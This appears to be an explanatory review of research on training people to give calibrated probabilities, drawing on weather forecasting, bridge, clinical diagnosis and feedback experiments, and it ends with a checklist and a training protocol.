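Guidance could make a forecaster calibrated without her learning anything. If rain follows 30% of the computer's 30% forecasts, she only has to copy them. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes the procedure of the experiment in Great Falls and Seattle, which shows whether forecasters did so. From December 1972 to March 1973, nine forecasters in Great Falls and six in Seattle gave one probability after studying everything except the guidance, and another after seeing it. The guidance combined a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on what had followed similar model output, such as how often measurable precipitation occurred when the model predicted 80% relative humidity.

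On average, the forecasters moved about 20% of the way from their first figure to the computer's. A forecaster who had said 30% and then saw guidance of 50% would typically move to 34%. Their scores before and after seeing the guidance were nearly identical.

| Office | Average before guidance | Average guidance | Average after guidance | Share with precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Falls | 19.8% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 12% |
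| Seattle | 34.9% | 42.8% | 35.1% | 28% |

The last column, summed from Murphy and Winkler's counts, shows that the guidance was itself poorly calibrated that winter. In Seattle the computer gave a chance of 80% or more on 210 occasions, and precipitation followed on only 54% of them. The Seattle forecasters also over-forecast, but their averages were much closer to the true frequency than the computer's, so copying the guidance would have made their calibration worse.

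The experiment therefore can't show how well-calibrated guidance affects a forecaster. It may also understate the influence of guidance in general. The forecasters saw the computer's figure only after looking at all the other information, and Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, suggest that the guidance might have had more effect if seen earlier. They add that local terrain strongly affects precipitation in these areas and that the guidance did not yet account for it well, which gave the forecasters a good reason to trust their own judgment. Over several years, a forecaster who reads guidance every day may also come to use probabilities the way the computer does, and comparing her figures before and after a single look would miss this.

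Good guidance doesn't seem to be necessary, though. The Philadelphia forecasters were well calibrated in the mid-1960s, when they probably didn't yet routinely use computed rain probabilities.

### Prompt and clear outcomes

Rain gauge readings provide clear feedback only if the forecaster and the person checking the forecast define the event the same way. In Hartford, the assessment of the forecasters depended on whether a trace counted as rain. Murphy and Winkler found in a survey that National Weather Service forecasters often defined precipitation and its probability differently from the official definitions.

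In one study, 14 forecasters in St. Louis estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so the area figure should never be lower than the highest gauge figure. It was lower on 59 of 770 occasions. On another 685 the two were equal, which is right only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge. This may be nearly true of widespread winter rain, but the area figure was higher on only 26 occasions. Experienced forecasters were apparently unsure what the area probability meant. Feedback on it would have been hard for them to use, because they could not have told whether they had forecast poorly or misunderstood the question.

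Forecasters may learn little from prompt, clear outcomes if they see them only one at a time. In Great Falls, after seeing the guidance, the forecasters gave a 10% chance 952 times, and precipitation followed 18 times, or 2%. They could have said 2% or 5%, but did so in only 29 of 2,646 forecasts. A single dry day looks like a success after either a 10% or a 2% forecast, so the error shows only when many outcomes are tallied. Each forecaster made about a hundred of these 10% forecasts, which would have been followed by about ten wet periods if they were calibrated, but on average only two occurred.

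Some of this error may be due to an unusually dry winter, since the forecasts covered five Montana towns that often share the same weather. But The Weather Channel's low-probability forecasts of precipitation show a similar pattern over fourteen months and 42 places. In both cases, the forecasters could see the outcomes within days but kept overestimating the chance of precipitation in dry weather.

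If forecasters need a tally, showing them one should improve their calibration. Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, tested this in the Zierikzee experiment, named after the Dutch town. They compared forecasters' probabilities from a first year with those from a second, after the forecasters had received feedback on their calibration, and concluded that the feedback helped.

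The comparison has no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to feedback. The forecasters had also gained a year's experience, which the paper's title mentions. They knew by then that someone was evaluating their probabilities, which might have made them more careful. Their models and observations could have improved too.

The weather could produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a forecaster's average stated chance of rain is 30% in both years, while rain occurs on 22% of days in the first year and 27% in the second. Her over-forecasting falls from eight percentage points to three, although she has changed nothing. A wetter second year would make any group of forecasters who initially overstated the chance of rain look better calibrated.

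A computer model's forecasts for the same days could help separate these causes. If an unchanged model also over-forecast less in the second year, the weather would be the likely reason. The pattern of improvement would also help. Forecasters who learn that their 20% forecasts are too high and their 70% forecasts are about right should lower only the 20% forecasts, while general experience probably would not have such a specific effect.

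Random assignment is a better solution. The Monkey Cage's *Two Lessons for Improving Forecasts* (2012) describes an experiment with 308 people who made weekly forecasts about politics and the economy for four weeks. One group learned how often changes of various sizes had occurred in the previous year, and another learned how far off its predictions had been the week before. A control group got neither. Everyone faced the same news and had the same practice, so if an informed group improved more than the control group, the information would be the likely cause. The experiment was about accuracy, but the design would work equally well for calibration.

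In the laboratory study *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and compared several types of feedback, given before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved participants' calibration and reduced over-forecasting. This makes it more plausible that feedback contributed to the improvement at Zierikzee, though it can't show how much.

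### Many similar cases

The psychologist Gideon Keren distinguished between related and unrelated items. Items are related when the outcome of one case helps the forecaster judge the next. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain ahead of a certain kind of front and the front arrives dry, she learns something about fronts that she can use next week. Trivia questions are unrelated, because learning the capital of Brazil doesn't help anyone name the longest river in Europe.

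A person can still learn from unrelated items that she is wrong more often than she thinks. She could then lower all her probabilities, but she wouldn't know which ones were too high. With related items she can learn how well a particular set of signs predicts the outcome, and so improve her resolution as well as her calibration.

Players of the card game bridge, like weather forecasters, judge similar events repeatedly. Two pairs of players bid against each other, and the winning pair must take a certain number of tricks to make its contract. Every deal is different, but the rules, the odds and the usual ways of failing stay the same, and the players find out within minutes whether the contract succeeded. In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Keren (1987) asked players for the probability that the contract would be made and found that experts were well calibrated.

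Amateurs did much worse in a later study that partly replicated Keren's. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, collected 2,318 predictions from 190 players at four tournaments in Warsaw. After the auction and before the first card was played, the players wrote down the probability that the contract would succeed. Contracts they considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, and those they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time.

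These results suggest that many similar cases with prompt outcomes are not enough. The Warsaw tournaments had 27 deals each, so someone who played once a week would see about 1,400 deals a year. Few weather forecasters make more forecasts than that for one place. Yet the amateurs' probabilities separated good contracts from bad ones only weakly.

One reason may be that amateurs don't keep a record they could learn from. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that bridge players rarely make their forecasts explicit and never say them aloud before the end of play. A player who vaguely felt that the contract was safe can easily remember that feeling later as a doubt. A weather forecaster can't do this, because she has published a number. Keren's experts presumably didn't write down probabilities in ordinary play either, but their knowledge of the odds may have been a substitute. Strong players learn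 how likely the missing cards are to divide in each way between two hands, so they can work out part of the probability instead of relying on a feeling.

Wishful thinking is another possible reason for the amateurs' poor calibration, since bridge players want a particular outcome and some can influence it. The declarer plays the hand, her partner shares the result but plays no part, and the two defenders try to make the contract fail. If players were optimistic, declarers and their partners would give the contract a higher probability of success than defenders would. If declarers overrated their own play, they would also give higher probabilities than their partners. In the Warsaw experiment, Krawczyk and Wilamowski found that all of them gave similar forecasts, so neither optimism nor declarers overrating their play seems to be the main cause.

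### Scoring, selection and incentives

Brier's score gives a forecaster a reason to state what she believes, but she may care more about how the public reacts. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, report on a 1972 survey of National Weather Service forecasters, to which 689 of 1,015 replied. About half were affected by their impressions of how the public interpreted their probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the climatological frequency.

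Shifting a forecast towards yes or no makes it overconfident, and shifting it towards the climatological frequency makes it underconfident, so the two effects would partly cancel out in a national average. The survey shows that forecasters still had other motives under official scoring, but it doesn't report how large their adjustments were.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski tested incentives directly. In two of their tournaments, three randomly chosen players received a fixed 100 złoty each (about 23 euros). In the other two, three players received between 0 and 200 złoty depending on their average Brier score. Paying for accuracy made no difference, and the researchers take this as a sign that the players were limited by their ability to judge the contracts rather than by their motivation.

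The payment was too small to settle the question. About 40 players made predictions in each of the tournaments that paid for accuracy, so each had roughly an 8% chance of receiving anything. If payment rose in proportion to the score, a player who improved her Brier score by 0.05, a substantial gain, could expect to earn less than one extra złoty, or about 18 euro cents. Everyone in a tournament also had the same payment scheme, so the comparison is effectively between two pairs of tournaments. Krawczyk and Wilamowski acknowledge that the players may already have been trying hard without the money.

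Prizes didn't do much for students either. In *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (2013), students made regular forecasts for a university course. Their skill rose at first and then levelled off, and a contest with prizes, introduced halfway through the 2011 semester, had mixed effects at best. The students did slightly better than a forecast of no change on the quantities that forecasting contests usually cover, but no better on more complex processes, such as those that influence precipitation. The study measured skill, not calibration, but it suggests that practice and prizes can't make up for a lack of knowledge about the atmosphere.

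*Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* describes experiments in which people learned the actual inflation rate after making their forecasts. They continued to do better after the feedback ended, which suggests that they had learned from it and were not just trying harder because they knew they would see their results. More feedback had no greater effect. Feedback also made the forecasts more erratic, and in one experiment this cancelled the benefit of reducing the over-forecasting.

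Selection could produce calibrated professionals even if nobody learned anything. People with poor judgment might leave forecasting early or never enter it, leaving only the naturally calibrated. Keren's result can't rule this out for bridge, because the experts may have had better judgment before they became experts. To find out, an investigator would have to follow the same players over several years, including those who quit.

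Sanders's students were well calibrated at forecasting weather, though they hadn't been through decades in a profession where poor forecasters drop out. This is some evidence that such selection isn't necessary. But they had chosen to study meteorology at a highly selective university, so their results don't show how ordinary people would have done with the same training.

### Physicians' estimates of pneumonia

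Physicians work under many of the conditions that seem to help weather forecasters. They see many patients with similar complaints, know a lot about medicine and have a test that can often settle the diagnosis. But *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients suspected of having it.

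The physicians were sensitive to how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom predicted pneumonia, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. They could therefore tell more likely cases from less likely ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high. Recalibration can correct this type of error, so it is puzzling that experience had not already corrected it.

Part of the answer may be that physicians don't see every outcome. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order a chest X-ray for patients they thought likelier to have pneumonia. Patients who go home without an X-ray may never get a definite diagnosis, whereas a rain gauge measures rainfall every day, whatever the forecast was.

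Suppose a physician gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia, and 10 of them have it. Her estimate is twice the true rate. But she orders X-rays only for the 30 who look sickest, and 7 of these show pneumonia, so the rate in her records is 23% and her estimate looks about right. The other three cases are among the 70 patients she sent home, and she will hear about them only if they come back.

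The bias arises because she used something besides her stated probability to choose whom to test. If she had X-rayed every patient she put at 20% or above and nobody below, her record at 20% would be accurate, but she would learn nothing about her lower estimates. Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, and that these cutoffs differed greatly. Two physicians in the same clinic could therefore see different samples of outcomes and draw different lessons from them.

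Another possible reason for the high estimates is the harm done by missing a case. Suppose that failing to X-ray a patient with pneumonia does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary X-ray. If the chance of pneumonia is p, the expected harm is 9p from skipping the X-ray and 1 − p from ordering it. These are equal when p is 10%, so the physician should order an X-ray for any patient whose chance is higher.

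The low threshold for ordering an X-ray already accounts for the danger of missing a case. A physician who also raises her estimate from 5% to 15% "to be safe" counts that danger twice and orders an X-ray that her original estimate doesn't justify. Weather forecasters have less reason to let the danger of a miss influence their estimates, since someone else decides whether to carry an umbrella or pour concrete. They may still raise a forecast to avoid complaints, but they don't bear the consequences of the decision in the same way.

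Overestimating the probability of disease doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* covers a later study with a similar finding and quotes Larson, who objects that the study did not examine how the wrong probabilities affected treatment. An error far from the physician's cutoff for treatment does the patient no harm, though it may mislead a colleague who relies on the number. Physicians may also have good reasons to leave their estimates as they are, which matters to anyone who hopes to train them.

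### A checklist for new tasks

The first two questions below need answers before the others. If the answer to either is no, feedback can mislead, and someone has to fix the outcome records before training starts.

1. Would the forecaster and the person keeping the record agree on what happened? They should settle the borderline cases in advance, such as a trace of rain or an object that a robot lifts and then drops.
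2. Does the outcome become known whatever the forecaster said? If she usually checks only the cases that worry her, the trainer needs to check a random sample of the rest.
3. Will there be enough cases? It takes about 84 independent forecasts at a single stated probability to detect a ten-point error, so a task that comes up ten times a year is unsuitable unless several forecasters can pool their records.
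4. Does the outcome of one case help with the next? If it doesn't, the most that feedback is likely to teach is a general increase or decrease in confidence.
5. Can the forecaster already tell likelier cases from less likely ones? Without any resolution she can become calibrated only by stating the base rate, and she would do better to study the subject first.
6. Who pays for a mistake? When the forecaster also makes the decision or takes the blame for a missed case, she should write down her probability before discussing what to do, and the trainer should score only the probability.
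7. Does she see a computed probability first? The trainer should record her estimate before and after she sees it, and check how well calibrated the computer has been in the same place and season.
8. Who will serve as the comparison? Giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters now and to the other half later costs little, and it separates the effect of the feedback from the effects of practice and of an easier year.

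## Choosing the kind of feedback

Once a task has reliable outcome records and enough cases, the trainer must choose what feedback to give the learner. The trainer can reveal each outcome as it arrives (outcome feedback), summarize how a long run of the learner's probabilities compared with the outcomes (performance feedback), or teach the learner more about the subject (environmental feedback). In experiments, performance feedback has mostly reduced overconfidence and environmental feedback has mostly improved discrimination, while results for outcome feedback conflict.

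### How much one outcome reveals

A learner can infer very little from one outcome about whether her estimate was right. Suppose she says 70%, the event happens, and she wonders whether 60% would have been a better estimate. The outcome favours 70% over 60% by a ratio of only 7 to 6, so if she thought the two figures equally likely to be right beforehand, she should now give a 54% chance that 70% was right. If the event had not happened, the chance that 60% was right would be 57%.

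Extreme probabilities are easier to test. If a learner says 100% and is wrong even once, it should not have been certain. One wrong answer at 90% is not a concern by itself, because a well-calibrated learner gets about one in ten of those answers wrong.

A learner could add up the outcomes herself, but she would have to remember every probability she stated, match it with the result, group the pairs by probability and work out the share of right answers in each group. Few people do this. A summary gives her those shares directly. The table below is an invented record of 200 two-choice questions. For each one, the learner picked an answer and stated the probability that it was right.

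| Stated probability | Answers | Correct if calibrated | Actually correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Her probabilities imply 150 correct answers, but she got 132, so she is overconfident by nine percentage points. For a calibrated person, the number correct would have a standard error of about 5.6, so a shortfall of 18 is very unlikely to be chance.

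She could not have learned this from the 70% row alone, because getting 18 answers right instead of 21 could easily be luck. Her clear errors are at the top of the scale, where she was wrong on six questions she called certain and her 90% answers were right less than three quarters of the time. She can start correcting this at once by no longer saying 100% and by saying about 75% when she would have said 90%.

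### Calibration summaries

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions. In each session, a learner made 200 probability judgments and then received comprehensive feedback. According to Stone and Opel, the judgments concerned general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. The feedback included a calibration graph, the Brier score and a measure of overconfidence, and the learner spent five to ten minutes discussing it with an experimenter.

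Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The training carried over to some other probability tasks but not to all.

Ten more sessions may have added so little because there was little left to learn. Suppose the learner in the table reads her summary and cuts her overconfidence from nine points to three. On the next 200 questions, the standard error of her average overconfidence is almost three points, so she can't tell the remaining three points from chance. Each later summary would have the same problem unless someone pooled several.

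The gain came mostly after the first summary, which also suggests that the feedback caused it. Improvement from practice alone should have been spread over the 2,200 judgments.

Before training, about a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks. Telling these people to be less confident would have made their calibration worse. A trainer therefore needs to measure each learner's calibration before giving advice.

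The content of the summary also matters. Benson and Önkal compared four groups of forecasters, who were predicting football games, according to Stone and Opel. One group received only outcomes, another received feedback on its calibration, and a third received feedback on its resolution. The fourth received covariance feedback, which comes from a different way of dividing up the Brier score. The parts of this division include the average bias, the scatter of the probabilities, and how far apart the probabilities are for events that happen and events that don't.

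Only calibration feedback clearly helped. People who received resolution or covariance feedback did about as well as those who received outcome feedback alone, and outcome feedback had very little effect.

The failure of resolution feedback is easy to understand. A forecaster who learns that her probabilities barely separate winning teams from losing ones still doesn't know which team will win on Saturday. The failure of covariance feedback is more surprising, because it includes a measure of bias. Perhaps a list of statistics is harder to use than a comparison of each stated probability with how often the predicted outcome occurred, which shows the forecaster which probabilities to change and by how much.

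The calibration group improved in a single step between the second and third sessions, after the second round of feedback. This may be because each session had only 55 forecasts. If the forecasters' probabilities were spread like those in the table, the standard error of their average overconfidence after one session would be about five points, so a nine-point error would not stand out until after the second session. The forecasters may also have needed a second look to understand the statistics.

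People who received performance feedback began rounding their probabilities to one digit, saying 0.7 where they might earlier have said 0.68. Those who received calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different values. Using fewer values could make calibration look better than it is, because chance errors in the calibration score grow with the number of values used. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster making 55 forecasts went from 15 different probabilities to six, her measured calibration error would fall from roughly 0.04 to 0.02. But the resolution group did not improve in the same way despite using fewer values, so this effect probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

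Stone and Opel report one experiment with the opposite result, in which Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found that personal performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Subjects had to come up with their own answers to general-knowledge questions and left more than a third blank. The analysis excluded the blanks, so few judgments per person remained. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback made people spread their answers over more categories, which raises measured discrimination even when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones any better.

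### Teaching the subject

Stone and Opel compared a calibration summary with teaching on the same task, using 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two named periods. After 45 minutes of training, they judged 100 new slides. Half of the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, based on a test with other students.

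All the students first heard a short talk about calibration. During training, 29 of them received their own calibration graph and discussed it with an experimenter for two to five minutes. The experimenter mainly advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where they were not appropriate, and each student had to repeat the advice before going on. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on art history, with a handout listing the characteristics of each period, and then practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task.

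| Training | Slides | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 56% → 58% | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Calibration graph | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 73% → 75% | 0.187 → 0.176 |
| Art lecture | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 57% → 71% | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Art lecture | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 74% → 81% | 0.177 → 0.152 |
| None | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 58% → 60% | 0.286 → 0.273 |
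| None | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 75% → 79% | 0.175 → 0.153 |

The students with graphs became less overconfident but no better at dating art. They mostly stopped saying 0% or 100% and gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. This left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides, which suggests they became more cautious about everything instead of correcting particular mistakes.

The untrained students also became a little less overconfident, so the graph's effect is smaller than it first appears. On the hard slides, the graph reduced overconfidence by about six points more than no training did, which was just large enough to be statistically significant. On the easy slides, the difference was about four points and could have been due to chance.

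The lecture greatly improved the students' knowledge. They knew they had learned something, but they had no way to find out how much. The lecture also made them more overconfident, clearly so on the easy slides. Their confidence rose by 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones, while their accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides and only seven on the easy ones.

Teaching doesn't always have this effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Stone and Opel describe, people studied samples of European and American handwriting. In the test they identified 71% of the samples correctly, compared with 51% for untrained people, and they were better calibrated. Part of the reason may be the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Training had made the samples easier, so people's confidence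 could seem more appropriate even if they were no better at judging probabilities.

Stone and Opel suggest another reason for the difference. Their lecture presented the signs of each period as fairly firm rules, so students may have expected to get nearly everything right. The people studying handwriting had to work out their own rules, so they had less reason to expect a big improvement. If this is correct, a teacher can reduce this overconfidence by saying how often each rule fails.

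Which training was better depends on what the forecasts are for. On the hard slides, the students with graphs still had a Brier score of 0.259 after training, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The students who heard the lecture scored 0.233, despite being more overconfident. Reducing overconfidence is therefore of limited value when the learner knows too little about the subject. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) goes further and suggests that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

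But calibration still matters to anyone who acts on a stated confidence. A buyer who trusts "100%" and pays for a Renaissance painting will lose money if such answers are often wrong, however much the seller knows about art. Stone and Opel recommend giving learners both kinds of training, but none of the groups in their experiment received both. Teaching the subject first would make sense, because a calibration summary from before the lecture would describe learners when they knew less and were less confident.

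### Outcomes and scores one at a time

Outcome feedback takes less work than a summary, because nobody has to collect and analyze a long series of judgments before the learner sees anything. It seemed to work in Niu and Harvey's *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*. People saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. They did this for ten countries and then for ten more. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody received feedback on the second ten.

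| Group in the first experiment | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 49% → 47% | 24 → 24 |
| No feedback | 56% → 60% | 29 → 38 |

The control group became more overconfident from one set of countries to the next. Feedback seems to have prevented this rise, but it did not make people less overconfident. Niu and Harvey suggest that overconfidence rose because people expected to improve with practice and didn't.

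Part of the rise in the control group's overconfidence may have been bad luck, however. The share of its forecasts that came within range (confidence minus overconfidence) fell from about 27% to 22%. That drop accounts for more than half of the rise, and with around 400 forecasts in each set, it could easily be chance. But in the second half the control group was still about 12 points more confident than the group with feedback, even though the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

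A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, is stronger evidence. Those who received feedback were about four points less overconfident than those who did not. The benefit remained in the second set of countries, but that was only ten more forecasts in the same sitting. The benefit was also modest. Even with feedback, people's Brier scores were around 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

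Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration in two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right and after each block what percentage of answers were right. Another group also received a score for each answer and, after each block, information on overall over- or underconfidence. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but this trait did not predict who would improve.

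Differences in measurement can explain only some of the conflict. Niu and Harvey's "calibration" score is one minus the Brier score, so it also reflects how accurate people were and how well they told easy countries from hard ones. But they also found an effect on the average gap between confidence and accuracy, a standard measure of overconfidence. The comparison matters too, since their first experiment shows a benefit only against a control group that got worse. But Martin and Mandel also had a control group, so they should have been able to detect that pattern.

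The amount of feedback is an even weaker explanation for the result with cities. In the inflation experiments, people who received feedback twice did as well as those who received it ten times, so two or three surprises may be enough to change someone's confidence.

The tasks differ more. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence when questions are related but not when they are unrelated. That rule would predict a benefit for questions about city populations, which are all of one kind, but Martin and Mandel's result counts against it. So does part of an older experiment by Subbotin, which Niu and Harvey also describe. People compared the sizes of European capitals or countries, and outcome feedback corrected underconfidence on easy pairs but did not reduce overconfidence on hard ones.

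The size of the surprise may matter more. In the inflation task, people were about 50% confident, but only a quarter of their forecasts came within range. Over ten countries, they would expect five successes and see two or three, which is hard to miss. With two-choice questions, guessing is right half the time, so overconfident people rarely get such a large surprise.

Stone and Opel reached a similar conclusion from earlier studies. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. Stankov and Crawford, however, found that learning the outcomes on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Subbotin's hard pairs don't fit this explanation well. No experiment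 described here has varied the size of the surprise within the inflation or city task.

Surprise doesn't explain why the block summaries failed, because people could see from them whether they were over- or underconfident. The summaries may have failed because a single overall figure is less useful than a table. From that figure, the learner with 200 answers would find out that she was nine points too confident, but not that her 50% and 60% answers were fine. Or they may have failed because nobody discussed the results with the learners, whereas an experimenter did so with both Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's learners and Stone and Opel's students. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give some learners the table alone and others the table with a conversation.

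Scoring each answer has another problem. The scores came from the Practical scoring rule, which Greenberg (2018) designed in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* to be intuitive for people whose predictions turn out right or wrong. Martin and Mandel describe it as a modification of the logarithmic rule, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty.

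Such rules reward honesty on average but not on every question. Suppose a learner says 90% on questions she gets right only 70% of the time. When she is right, her Brier score is 0.01, while an honest 70% would have scored 0.09. When she is wrong, she scores 0.81 instead of 0.49. Her average is worse, 0.25 instead of 0.21, but she gets a better score by being overconfident on seven questions out of ten. The same happens with the logarithmic rule, because a higher probability always scores better when the answer is right. A learner who looks at her score after each question will therefore usually see her exaggeration rewarded.

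### Learning from a computer's probabilities

Learners might also become better calibrated by watching a computer express uncertainty about the same cases. The preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices recruited online judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and too many of them can indicate cancer.

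After studying 40 examples, the novices judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. They judged another 100 and saw a computer classifier's prediction after each. Then they judged new cells with no help or feedback. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers told the novices so. What differed was how each group of 100 people saw its predictions:

- **Cautious probabilities.** These were the classifier's original output. The researchers had trained it on human probability judgments, so it was less certain than its accuracy warranted.
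- **Recalibrated probabilities.** These matched the classifier's accuracy, so more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- **Categories.** The classifier's answer appeared only as "blast" or "non-blast".

The people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other two groups hardly changed. In the group that improved, calibration error, the second term of Murphy's formula, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The square root of this error, which is the typical gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency, fell from about 25 percentage points to 20.

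Their ability to recognize the cells did not improve more than anyone else's. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups. Resolution rose slightly among those who saw the cautious probabilities, but the difference from the other groups could have been due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether people had learned which cells call for caution. They recalibrated everyone's judgments from before and after, which cancels out any uniform shift towards 50%. If people had learned to be more cautious about the difficult cells than the others, their recalibrated judgments would have become more informative. Those judgments improved only slightly, and no more than the judgments of people who had seen categories. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the other results, and people seem to have copied the classifier's general level of certainty.

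This also explains why the better-calibrated display didn't help. The novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. A classifier that is right 94% of the time should often be nearly certain, but its confidence was a bad example for much less accurate people. The cautious display happened to suit them. Someone who was too cautious would probably need a more confident display, though the experiment did not test this.

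The group that saw categories is also relevant to the dispute over outcome feedback. After seeing 100 true answers, these people saw 100 more answers that were right 94% of the time, and their calibration error stayed the same. This fits Martin and Mandel's finding better than Niu and Harvey's. But every group received true answers at the start, so the experiment can't show whether people would have become more overconfident without them.

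No participant received a calibration table, so the experiment doesn't show whether watching a classifier works as well as a summary. All testing took place in the same session. A trainer who adopts the method should tell learners that the display is deliberately cautious. Otherwise they might think the classifier is less reliable than it is and ignore its advice when they need it. The preprint likewise recommends keeping the classifier's calibrated probabilities available and being open about any change to them.

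### A training protocol

This protocol is for tasks where the learner can make several hundred judgments and the correct answer to each becomes known. No experiment has tested the whole protocol, and some of its numbers come from the calculations above.

1. **Collect 200 judgments without feedback.** Ask for multiples of 10%. If the learner's answers are spread like those in the table, the standard error of her average overconfidence will be about three points. With 100 judgments it will be four, and with 50 nearly six. Prepare 400 questions and divide them at random between this round and the next, because a change in difficulty could look like a change in calibration.

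2. **Finish any teaching first.** If the learner takes a course later, collect a new set of judgments afterwards, since her confidence may have risen faster than her knowledge. If her Brier score is worse than 0.25, a calibration summary may help, but she probably also needs to know more about the subject.

3. **Decide whether she needs correcting.** An average error below about six points could be chance. If no single row of her table stands out either, tell her to carry on as before.

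4. **Show her a table.** Each row should give a stated probability, the number of judgments, the number of events expected and the number that happened. Merge neighbouring rows that have fewer than about 20 judgments. Below the table, give her average overconfidence and her Brier score. Leave out the resolution and covariance statistics, which did not help Benson and Önkal's forecasters.

5. **Discuss it for five to ten minutes before she makes any more judgments.** Ask her to say what she will change, and make it specific: "my 90% answers should be about 75%" is better than "I should be less confident". Let her keep the table.

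6. **Collect another 200 judgments on new questions and show her a second table.** This will reveal whether she has overcorrected. If the remaining error is below six points, stop there and pool her later judgments until there are enough to detect a smaller one. Someone who can make only 50 judgments a week should get her first table after four weeks, not a new one every week.

7. **Do not show a score after each judgment.** Individual outcomes can help her learn the subject, but the trainer should not count on them to correct her confidence. If learners do see outcomes, the control group should see them too.

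8. **Give a randomly chosen half of the learners their first table only after the second round.** Compare the two halves on the change in overconfidence, and report accuracy and Brier scores as well. In Stone and Opel's experiment, with 25 to 29 students per group, a six-point advantage on the hard slides was barely detectable. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, a trainer would need roughly twice as many, or about 55 learners in each half.

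## Testing whether training carries over to new questions

An employer who pays for an analyst to practice calibration on trivia needs the training to transfer, meaning that her probabilities also improve on questions that were not part of it. These may be new items of the same kind, such as another pair of cities to compare, or they may differ in topic, difficulty or the kind of response they ask for, such as a range instead of true or false. In experiments, people's gains have usually carried over to new items of the same kind, but only partly or not at all to new topics and tasks. When the difficulty changes, training can make calibration worse.

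### New items and new topics

In studies where calibration summaries have improved people's calibration, they have done so on new items. Stone and Opel's students, for example, judged 100 slides they had not seen before. Remembered answers can't explain the gains in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training sessions either, because their learners were told how well calibrated they had been but never which answers were right (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*).

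Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on a series of tasks and then tested them on a separate one. Calibration improved on the untrained task, but less than on the trained ones, according to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found limited transfer after 11 training sessions, with modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others. The gains seem to have depended on how closely a task resembled the training.

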